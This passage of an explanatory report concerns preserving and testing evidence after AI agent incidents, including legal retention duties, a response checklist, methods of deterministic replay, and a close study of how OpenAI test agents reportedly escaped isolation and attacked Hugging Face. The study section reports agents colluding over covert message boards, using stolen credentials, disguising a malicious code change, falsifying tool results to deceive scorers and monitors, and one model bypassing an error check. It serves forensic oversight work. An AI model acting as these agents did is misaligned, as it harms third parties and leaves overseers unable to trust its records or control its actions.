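Neither the EU's incident rules nor the California and New York reporting requirements mention chain of thought or activations. Chain of thought could count as one of the "outputs" in the Code of Practice's root cause analysis, but a developer could also count only the agent's actions and final answers. Activations fit none of the required items. A developer could therefore meet its reporting duties and still leave investigators without either kind of evidence.

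Regulators can obtain more in some cases. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act for general-purpose models, can order a company to provide access to an AI system, explain it, and retain all the data and documents needed to check compliance. These powers cover systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and AI built into the largest online platforms. A national authority would normally oversee the ticket company's own agent instead, since it is built on a rented model.

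A retention order can save a transcript due for deletion next month, but it can't recover activations that were never saved. An order for access to the model is of little use if the developer has updated it since the incident and kept no copy of the earlier version. In these cases, the law depends on the company having already saved the tokens, settings and weights.

### Preserving evidence for a lawsuit

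In the United States, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, even if nobody has filed one. For the ticket company, this duty probably began the morning after the deletion, when staff realised that customers' bookings were gone. Its lawyers should then issue a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting anything relevant, whether by hand or automatically.

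Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs what happens when a party loses electronic records. It applies if the party should have preserved the information but failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and no one can restore or replace what was lost. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting that side present evidence about the loss. The court can impose the harshest penalties only if it finds that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. It may then presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the party, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against the party.

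Suppose the ticket company's agent had been OpenClaw and a restart had deleted the logs from that night. If an engineer restarted it without thinking, the company might have to pay for a search of other machines, or the loss might be discussed at trial. If a manager ordered the restart to get rid of the logs, the company could lose the case.

The rule penalises the loss of information that a party should have preserved, so the company should not face a claim over activations that disappeared before anyone expected a lawsuit. But if the monitor had saved a capture from that night, the capture would be an ordinary electronic record, and the hold should stop its routine deletion. The test of whether anyone can "restore or replace" lost information may also favour companies that can recompute activations. A company that has lost its saved activations but kept the tokens, the settings and access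 to the weights can argue that it has lost nothing permanently. The provider may own the weights, so the company should ask it in writing to keep the exact version available.

### When preservation conflicts with a promise to delete

A litigation hold can conflict with a company's privacy promises. In May 2025, in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removed within 30 days, and data that privacy laws might require it to erase. The publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to bypass paywalls were especially likely to delete their chats. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users who had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein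 upheld the order in June.

The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats, effective September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue saving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified. The court then ordered the company to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

The New York Times's dispute with OpenAI was about what a model had told millions of users, so almost any chat could have been relevant. The ticket company's case concerns one agent on one night, so the company can offer a much narrower hold that covers that run, other runs with the same credential, and the monitor's records. It should put that scope in writing early, before a court has to choose one. The EU's data protection rules let a company refuse an erasure request to the extent that it needs the data for a legal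 claim, and that exception is easier to defend for one transcript than for every customer's history. The New York Times order didn't cover customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had no stored text to keep. Such an agreement protects privacy, but after an incident the customer's own log may be the only copy of the model's input.

### The first 72 hours

A company can meet all of these duties with one procedure, whether or not it faces a 72-hour deadline. Most of the work belongs in the first day, because the evidence starts to disappear immediately.

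1. **Stop the agent without erasing it.** The ticket company should pause the agent's process, revoke its credential and cut its network connection. If the agent runs on the company's own machine, someone should copy the machine's memory before shutting it down. Other runs of the same agent may need to stop too.
2. **Freeze the logs and the environment.** This means turning off automatic deletion, taking snapshots of the surviving volumes and copying the session files before anyone restarts anything. The storage provider should receive a written request to keep its own record of the deletion. The company should hash each copy and send the hashes to its insurer or lawyer.
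3. **Keep the weights runnable.** The company records the model version and every setting that a rerun depends on, and sends the provider its written request to keep that version.
4. **Save the monitor's state.** Somebody will want to lower the alarm threshold that same morning. The old settings and scores should go into the archive first, along with any buffer of recent activations.
5. **Record who touched what.** One person should control access to the evidence and note every login, copy and command with its time. Asking the agent why it deleted the volume also changes the evidence, since the question and the answer join its transcript and may enter its memory files. Anyone who wants to ask should use a copy.
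6. **Report facts separately from causes.** The first report can state that at 02:14 the agent deleted the volume "cust-old", which held the live customer database, and name the credential it used. It should not add that the agent mistook the volume for a leftover copy. Anthropic had to withdraw an early statement about what its own models believed.

The first two steps can conflict. If the agent is still deleting volumes, the company has to cut it off immediately, even though it may lose whatever is in memory. If the agent is idle, there is time to copy the memory first. The company should establish in advance which tools can pause an agent and which can only kill it, so the person on call doesn't have to work this out alone.

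Getting the business running again can also destroy evidence. Restoring the database to the original disk could overwrite traces of what was there, so the company should restore it to a new disk, which costs some money but takes little time. Revoking the agent's credential is safer than deleting its account, because some services delete an account's history along with it. The company can make an urgent correction to the system prompt once it has saved the old text and, where Article 73 applies, notified the authority.

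The preserved copy can itself be dangerous. It may contain working passwords and customers' personal data, and if the agent is rerun with access to the live servers, it could repeat the deletion. Encrypting the copy, as OpenAI did with its prototype, protects the public and preserves the evidence, as long as someone also keeps the key and an isolated environment in which the model can still run.

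## Checking whether the record is complete and true

Once the ticket company has preserved its evidence, an investigator has to check whether anything is missing and whether the entries are true. A tamper-evident log doesn't settle either question, because it protects only what somebody captured. Outside investigators made the most detailed public attempt to test a record of agents' behaviour after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and they published their methods and many of their own mistakes.

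OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent received a piece of software with a known vulnerability and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

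Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days at OpenAI's offices between July 29 and August 16. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so AI models did most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI. The investigators took no other payment.

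They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored its tasks. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they inferred from the test's published paper that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the agents' mistaken belief gave them a reason to falsify the records that investigators later relied on.

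### Tracing a hundred messages

The message board gave the investigators a list of agents' actions separate from the transcripts. Some agent must have written each message, so a complete set of transcripts should show an agent writing it.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board, found 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those to an author. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six of the 15. It then repeated the test on about 300 attack messages and traced 25%. It estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, so any account based on them would have omitted most of the attack.

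OpenAI then supplied every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that came from the two models involved and mentioned the board's location, 1,196 in all. An outsider can work out what a simple rule like this would miss, which is much harder when a company picks the transcripts that seem relevant.

With the larger set, the investigators sampled another 100 messages. An AI analyst found the exact action behind 93 of them, found only the probable author of six more, and could not trace the last one. The published breakdown adds up to 101, perhaps because it counts a message from a background script twice. Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts captured slightly over 90% of the activity on the board. The second figure is lower because some transcripts have gaps or end too early.

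If 99 of 100 sampled messages trace to known agents, the true share could plausibly be as low as 94.6%, so "well over 95%" is slightly too confident based on the sample alone. If 93 trace to an exact action, the true share probably lies between 86% and 97%. The investigators also used a separate method to estimate how much activity one kind of gap had removed, and the result was consistent with the sample.

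Random sampling can estimate how much is missing overall, but it is a poor way to rule out a single important omission. Suppose one agent wrote 63 of the roughly 63,000 ordinary messages, and its transcript is missing. A random sample of 100 messages would include any of that agent's messages only about 10% of the time. If that agent had led the attack, the dataset could pass the test while missing its most important transcript.

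The sample also covers only one board. The same agents left messages elsewhere in Artifactory, and some passed files through outside services or through Hugging Face itself. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through Artifactory, a figure the investigators found plausible but did not check carefully. The estimate does not cover messages sent by other routes. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter pointing out that researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had apparently used the site to communicate for weeks, and no sample from the Artifactory board could have revealed this.

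The transcript counts may reflect a similar gap. The sets of 285 and 1,196 contain only about 1,300 different transcripts between them, so roughly a hundred from OpenAI's original selection did not match the later rule. The agents in those transcripts may have had nothing to do with the attack, or may have taken part without using the main board.

Finally, a sample can't include messages that were deleted before it was taken. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators found attempts to delete or edit messages but none that succeeded, though they had no transcripts from the week before the copy.

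### Missing times and missing hours

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent learned the time, for instance by checking the date on its computer, and estimated the rest from the number of steps in between. If an agent saw 14:00 and then, 60 steps later, 14:30, they would estimate 14:10 for the twentieth step after the first reading.

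To test the method, they hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and measured the error. In about 139,000 trials, half the estimates were within 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. These results overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, so most of the hidden ones had close neighbours.

OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions. Times that agents had seen, available for ten of the actions, were accurate to within seconds. Estimated times for the other ten were accurate to within a few minutes. With only ten estimates checked, as many as a quarter of all estimates could still be seriously wrong. The investigators acknowledge that estimates near the ends of a run, or far from any known time, may be hours off.

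Such timing errors matter when a conclusion depends on the order of events. At least three agents seem to have falsified a tool call before the agent that announced the technique to the board did. The investigators suggest that the earlier agents may not have publicised their methods, or that the reconstructed times may be wrong. At the ticket company, a three-minute error could make a warning sent before the 02:14 deletion appear to have been sent after it. An agent that ignored the warning would then seem not to have received it before the deletion.

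Other gaps came from resets of the containers, the isolated computing environments in which agents ran. A reset erased the recent part of the transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but left its messages on the board. One agent remarked in its reasoning that it could see messages it did not remember sending. The investigators estimated that resets erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Some transcripts also stopped too soon. In two cases, a message that the agent had apparently written appeared on the board after its transcript ended, 30 minutes later in one case and two hours later in the other.

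A random loss of 3–4% would do little harm, but Wijk and colleagues saw weak signs that agents' experiments with tampering caused some of the resets. If they did, records are more likely to be missing where an investigator most needs them.

### False entries in an authentic record

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls. The agents had interfered with the system that carries out their commands. As a result, a transcript could show a false result, or show a command that never ran in place of the one that did. In one trial, a command that should have printed one word returned another. The transcripts accurately recorded what the compromised system returned, and nobody altered them afterwards.

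OpenAI appears to disagree, writing that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. But the false results appear in the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators. OpenAI may have meant that no agent rewrote a log afterward, which is consistent with what the investigators found, or its monitors may read a different log. Neither report addresses the discrepancy, because both came out on the same day and the investigators had not seen OpenAI's beforehand.

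Every falsified call that the investigators found was a small, obvious trial. This isn't strong evidence against larger deceptions, because a careful forgery is designed to look normal and their search could miss it. The search even missed tampering by the agent that had started the message board, and the investigators learned of that tampering separately. They therefore treat 7% as a minimum.

The investigators still think extensive forgery is unlikely. Agents had to set up the deception with commands that appear in the transcript, so an investigator can at least see where the record stops being trustworthy. The step from crude trials to a forgery that leaves no trace is also large, and the investigators would have expected to find some cases in between. They also didn't see agents announce such a success on the board, though they didn't search thoroughly. These arguments are reasonable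 for the week they studied but weaker for the following days, when agents gained much more control over OpenAI's systems.

Records that the agents could not access would be better evidence. OpenAI established its connection to the attack by comparing its records with Hugging Face's. OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its break-in, and that its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory system.

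The same comparison could test the transcripts. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face's analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions by the intruders. An investigator could draw 100 of these at random and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts. This would catch an agent that attacked without posting anything, which a sample from the message board would miss. It would also expose a false entry in the transcripts, since Hugging Face's log would show what the command did.

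### An analyst that is also a suspect

If the 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens each, one person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need about 65 years to finish them. The investigators instead used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which often managed large teams of copies of itself. It searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators had time to read.

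Wijk and colleagues caught several errors. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls, which the investigators discovered only on their third visit. A search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which between three and six were real. Wijk and colleagues expect that other errors remain, and think that a competent person with enough time would not have made most of the errors they found.

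The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a description that made it look like a routine test. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh because the agent had obtained approval from the message board, even though that approval came from the other attackers.

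Sol was one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. It had cooperated with other agents in activity that its own reasoning described as out of bounds. The investigators found no case of Sol lying in its analysis, but they doubt they would have detected one. Even without lying, Sol could misjudge the transcripts. If training had taught it to treat another agent's approval as permission, it might see nothing wrong when an agent in a transcript did the same.

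A model from another developer would be a better second reader than another copy of Sol, because it is less likely to make the same errors as Sol. People could then read the passages the two models disagree on and a random sample of those they agree on. The investigators did read some randomly chosen passages, as well as those their analysts selected. It would also help to remove the models' names from the transcripts and to check whether Sol was more lenient on the 122 transcripts from its own runs.

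An investigator can estimate how many cases an analyst misses by planting known ones. For example, the investigator could add 50 false tool calls, some crude and some careful, to copies of the transcripts and run the search again. If the analyst found 45, its catch rate would be about 90%, with a plausible range of 78–97%. The 96 real cases already found would then suggest a true total of about 107. This estimate would hold only for forgeries similar to the planted ones, but reporting the catch rate for careful forgeries separately would show how far to trust a search that finds nothing.

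Some checks don't need an AI analyst's judgement. Anyone with the files can rerun the keyword search that selected the transcripts and get the same result. Software can also check that every passage an analyst quotes appears in the transcript, which would catch invented quotes but not a misleading summary.

### Who decided what the investigators saw

OpenAI chose the dates in scope, June 26 to July 13, and almost everything the investigators read came from the last week of that period. OpenAI explained that an agent first gained administrator access to Artifactory on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on July 13. Those dates fit a narrow investigation of the attack, but they exclude the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued until July 19.

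The two sides also agreed on seven questions, covering matters such as the order of events, the agents' reasoning and whether they concealed their actions. The scope did not include how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

The investigators also could not run the encrypted prototype, which powered about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not change a line in a transcript and see whether the model would still have joined the attack.

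OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest of the more than 100 in their private version. In return, they could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without letting them disclose the removal, and they wrote that it had not. This safeguard is useful because it can warn readers about a serious omission without revealing its content. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but they admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions.

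Critics objected to letting the company under investigation set the terms. Representative Casar's office published a letter arguing that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the information publicly. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* describes a coalition's request for a government investigation supported by independent auditors. Arnold and Llerena, quoted in Common Dreams, want a federal body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States. This body would have its own experts and the power to compel documents and testimony, and could work with groups such as METR.

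Wijk and colleagues nevertheless call the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI let them in while its own investigation was still under way, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let its researchers answer questions. It also raised their limit for using its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Most importantly, it responded when they found that their data was incomplete. They had planned one two-day visit, and OpenAI invited them back twice. Platformer points out that no American law required OpenAI to give outsiders this access.

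The critics have the stronger case on what should happen next time. The investigators learned of the falsified tool calls only because OpenAI chose to invite them back a third time. If OpenAI had declined, they would have had to publish an account based on about 30% of the activity, or publish nothing. A company with more to hide could have stopped after the first visit. A federal investigator with legal powers would not need the company's goodwill to obtain the other 70%, but would still need METR's methods because the transcripts would be no easier to read.

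### What METR had asked for, and what OpenAI found itself

METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR asked AI companies to track all incidents in which agents act against people's intentions, and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The agreement with OpenAI amounted to a narrower investigation.

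| | METR's proposal | METR and Redwood's investigation | OpenAI's own report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | The whole incident and its origins in training | Mostly July 7–13 | May to late July |
| Transcripts | Complete, or the environments needed to recreate them | About 1,300 | Millions of training and test runs, which AI monitors searched |
| Running the models | All models involved | Main model unavailable | A new test of how often a model attacks infrastructure |
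| Causes in training | Searches of training data and, ideally, retraining without parts of it | Out of scope | Searches of past training runs |
| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers | Its own staff, with outside advisers |
| Control over publication | Independent researchers lead or review | OpenAI could redact | OpenAI |

OpenAI's report covers much that the outsiders could not examine, including several missed warnings. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory in the same way, but they advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7, and the agents had a new board within about a day. The leaders handling the crash had not understood the significance of the first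 board.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, during a training run that contributed to the prototype, agents probed off-limits systems and shared data through prohibited channels more and more often. Some of this behaviour earned reward, which would have reinforced it. This plausibly explains where the behaviour came from, but OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the rewarded cases to see whether the behaviour disappears. Its searches also relied on monitors it had improved using what it learned from the incident. The same hindsight affects its claim that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

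Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI counted 198 of 898 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever answered correctly. If both figures are right, some models must have produced correct flags for impossible tasks. They could have done so by other routes, since OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. An investigator could read the successful runs on tasks that the creators consider impossible, which might reveal cheating that began well before July.

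### A checklist for testing a record

The ticket company has one agent and one night to account for, so it can test its record in a few days:

1. **Get the selection rule in writing.** The investigator should know exactly how the company or provider chose the files, then run a different search and see what else turns up.
2. **Sample in both directions.** Deletions and listings drawn from the storage provider's log should appear in the transcript, and tool calls drawn from the transcript should appear in the provider's log. A failure in the first direction suggests an omission, and one in the second suggests an invention.
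3. **Check decisive events individually.** A 95% match says little about the deletion itself, which needs its own confirmation from outside the agent's reach.
4. **Map the gaps.** For each one, note when it starts and ends, what the agent was doing just before, and whether the agent could have caused it.
5. **Test the clocks.** Compare some times with an exact source, including times from stretches where the log has few entries.
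6. **Plant false entries in a copy.** The share that the search finds indicates how much weight a clean result can bear.
7. **Use more than one analyst.** At least one should come from a different developer than the agent's model, and a person should read a random sample as well as the highlights.
8. **Publish the terms.** A reader needs to know who set the scope, who could have altered the evidence before anyone copied it, and what the company withheld.

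## Replaying a decision that was partly random

Suppose the ticket company's record passes these checks. An investigator gives the same model the transcript up to 02:13 and lets the agent continue. This time the agent asks the engineer what "cust-old" contains, and deletes nothing. The record may still be accurate, because a language model can respond to the same input in different ways. The investigator first needs to know what could have caused the difference.

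### How a model picks a token

At each step, the network computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the system always takes the token with the highest logit. At higher temperatures, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding the least likely ones.

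According to Karvonen and colleagues, most modern serving software makes this draw with the Gumbel-max method. For each token, the software draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes gᵢ = −log(−log u). It then picks the token with the largest log pᵢ + gᵢ, where pᵢ is the token's probability. With this form of noise, the chance of picking each token is exactly pᵢ.

To keep the example small, suppose the agent had only three ways to continue at 02:13:

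| Continuation | Probability | log p | Noise g | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the volume's contents | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.2 | −0.31 |
| Ask the engineer | 0.3 | −1.20 | −0.3 | −1.50 |
| Delete the volume | 0.1 | −2.30 | 2.4 | 0.10 |

The deletion wins, although it was the least likely option. Noise of 2.4 or more occurs in about 9% of draws.

The noise comes from a pseudorandom generator, which produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. If the company logged the seed, an investigator with the same probabilities can regenerate 0.2, −0.3 and 2.4, and the replay will select the deletion every time. The investigator also needs the sampling code, because the same seed can lead to a different choice under a different sampling method. Some software, including Hugging Face's, draws a single random number and picks a token from the cumulative probabilities.

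Customers of hosted models can rarely do this. OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023 but promised only a "best effort" at repeatable output. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, warned that longer answers were generally less repeatable. According to a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, the company has since deprecated the setting in one interface and doesn't offer it in another. If the ticket company rents its model, probably only the provider can replay a decision exactly.

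### Why a seed is not enough

Even with the same seed, the logits can differ slightly between runs. Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The paper also reports that adding eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different results, although the true total was zero.

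Thinking Machines found that the same prompt can produce different logits mainly because the size of the server's batch varies. A shared server handles many users' requests in one batch, and it divides up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The agent's logits at 02:13 therefore depended slightly on how busy the server was, which the ticket company couldn't see. People often blame the unpredictable order in which a GPU's many processors can finish their work, but a server that processes exactly the same set of requests again will normally produce exactly the same numbers.

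A tiny difference matters only when two tokens are almost tied. In the example, the deletion won by 0.41, so a rounding difference of 0.01 would have changed nothing. If the noise for listing the contents had been 0.6 instead of 0.2, the deletion would have won by only 0.008, and the same rounding difference could have prevented it. Once one token changes, the model continues from a different text, so the two runs can diverge further.

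Feeding the saved tokens to the model all at once, instead of generating them one at a time, can also introduce a difference. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that this changes how the model's attention step groups its sums.

Mixture-of-experts models can add another source of variation. They send each token to a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. Karvonen and colleagues note that where an expert can take only a limited number of tokens from each batch, other users' requests can affect which experts process the agent's tokens.

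The model may also have changed since the incident. OpenAI regularly replaces the model behind the name "chat-latest", and its *Changelog* (2026) records an update on November 24. Because providers change their models, Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls a simple rerun "a new experiment, not a reproduction". Finally, the agent's surroundings have changed, since the volume it deleted no longer exists.

### Making a busy server repeatable

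To measure the effect of batching alone, Thinking Machines set the temperature to zero and asked Qwen3-235B, an open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The fix was to rewrite the calculations so that they always add the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. For example, to compute attention over 1,000 earlier tokens, ordinary software might split the tokens into four pieces of 250 when the server is quiet and into fewer pieces when it is busy. The rewritten version always uses pieces of 256, with 232 left over at the end. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers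 took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the rewritten version, and 42 seconds with the rewritten version and better attention code.

By late 2026, this feature was available in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes it as still in beta and lists models on which it works, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The slowdown has also decreased. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, keeps most of the fast code and fixes only the few values through which the batch affects the choice of calculation. It raised the time per output token by 4–17%, while the built-in deterministic modes of vLLM and a rival program, SGLang, raised it by 67% at best and made it ten times as long at worst.

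Xin and colleagues also tested replay much as an investigator would use it. They sampled 512 answers to maths problems at a temperature of 1 with fixed seeds, then regenerated them in different batches. All 512 matched the originals bit for bit on each of three models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Exact replay requires the same hardware, software and settings.

Their measurements of an ordinary server suggest how much variation to expect without such a system. At a temperature of zero, changing the server's load altered the text of Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers to 790 of 1,319 maths problems, but changed the final result for only 33. An agent's wording may likewise vary much more often than its actions, though an investigation may concern a case where the action does vary.

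A deterministic mode doesn't guarantee repeatable results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared logits while varying the batch, the way the server divided the prompt, and its reuse of earlier work. They also compared the logits from generating text with those from reading it back. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every test. On Gemma 3 4B, the modes of vLLM and a second program both failed in every category, and some configurations matched in five or fewer of 384 comparisons between generating and reading. vLLM's list of tested models includes a version of Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3, so a company should at least check the list before relying on the feature. The paper's own system, also called Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons and has a computer-checked proof, but it is slower than an ordinary server.

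Developers also have a reason to adopt these systems for training. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers and another learns from them, and training can fail if the two compute different probabilities. In one of Xin and colleagues' experiments, the reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 with ordinary software but kept rising with Detent. Qin and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4's training already uses batch-invariant calculations.

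Deterministic mode has to be on when the incident happens. If the provider was serving the agent normally at 02:13, switching to deterministic mode later makes the reruns match each other, but not necessarily the original. The alternative is to record the batch size and the other settings that affect rounding, as Cankaya does.

### Checking a transcript token by token

When exact replay fails, an investigator can still test whether the recorded output could have come from the stated model. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, the investigator feeds the whole transcript to a trusted copy of the model, which gives the logits at every position in one pass. The investigator then regenerates the noise from the logged seed and adds it to the logits. At each position, the token with the highest total should have been chosen. The score is zero if the transcript has that token, and otherwise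 it is the gap between the two tokens' totals. The check continues from the recorded token either way, so one mismatch doesn't affect the later comparisons as it would in an ordinary rerun.

The table shows how often the recorded token was the expected one, to the nearest percent.

| What produced the text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated model, with the same type of GPU and software | 99% | 99% | 100% |
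| The stated model, on different GPUs or software | 99% | 99% | 95–98% |
| Working memory stored at 8-bit precision | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| The wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

Even with the wrong seed, a replay matches most tokens, because often only one next token makes sense. A high match rate is weak evidence unless the investigator knows the match rate to expect from an honest run. Rather than counting matches, Karvonen and colleagues average the gaps over many tokens. For the two smaller models, 100–500 tokens were enough to detect compressed weights or a wrong seed, while detecting the 8-bit working memory usually took 1,000–5,000.

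The method is designed to judge a batch of output, but the gap at a single decisive token can also be informative. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, the gap exceeded 0.12 for only about one token in a thousand. If the volume name in the recorded command trailed another name by 6, the investigator should look for signs that somebody edited the log. A gap that large wouldn't prove tampering, since large gaps occasionally occur in honest runs.

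Unlike an activation fingerprint, this check can catch text that someone invented and then ran through the model. It works only if the seed was fixed beforehand, because someone who could choose the seed afterwards would need to try only about ten seeds on average to get an outcome that had a 10% chance. The provider should record the seed in a tamper-evident log before the model generates its first token.

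A poor match can also have an innocent cause. When Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, two of the three with the poorest matches were formatting prompts with an older template. The method requires the model's weights. The researchers didn't test it on speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. To check such output, an investigator might need a record of which drafted tokens the main model accepted.

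### Exact replay and resampling

Exact replay reruns the model with the same seed and arithmetic so that it produces the same tokens. Resampling restarts the model many times from the same point in the transcript, with fresh random numbers each time. In the example, 1,000 exact replays would all produce the deletion, while 1,000 resampled runs would produce it about 100 times.

| | Exact replay | Resampling |
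|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | Do the recorded input, model and seed produce the recorded output? | How often does the agent take this action from this point? |
| Runs needed | One | Dozens to thousands |
| What it requires | The weights, seed, sampling code and original set-up | The transcript and access to the same model version |
| What it leaves open | Whether the action was typical | Whether the recorded output is genuine |

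A successful exact replay shows that the record is consistent, but it can't show that the input was true, and neither can a proof of inference. If an agent had falsified a tool result, the replay would reproduce the agent's response to the false result.

Resampling is useful even if the investigator has the logits, because it counts every run in which the agent deletes the volume, including runs where it uses a different command or reasons differently first. With the logits, the investigator can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the original deletion command, but this gives only the probability of that exact command.

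The result depends on where the reruns start. The agent might delete the volume in 90% of reruns that start just after it wrote that "cust-old" looks like a leftover copy, but in 10% of those that start before it wrote this. Both figures could be correct, so a report should always give the starting point.

A live monitor needs neither method. At 02:13 the monitor intercepted the command before it ran, so there was nothing to reconstruct. The monitor also didn't need to estimate how likely the agent had been to write the command, because it would have destroyed the same data whether that probability was 10% or 90%.

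### What the reruns can show

Results from a small number of reruns are easy to misread. If an action has a 10% chance of occurring in each run, there is about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that it never appears in 20 independent reruns.

| True chance of the action | Probability of missing it in 20 reruns | Probability of missing it in 100 reruns | Reruns needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
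| 10% | 12% | Under 0.01% | 29 |
| 3% | 54% | 5% | 99 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 2,995 |

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports a case in which Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, had to add an automatic error check to some code, but existing errors made the check block its work. The model got around the check in 13% of runs. Someone who reran the task 20 times would have had a 6% chance of never seeing this.

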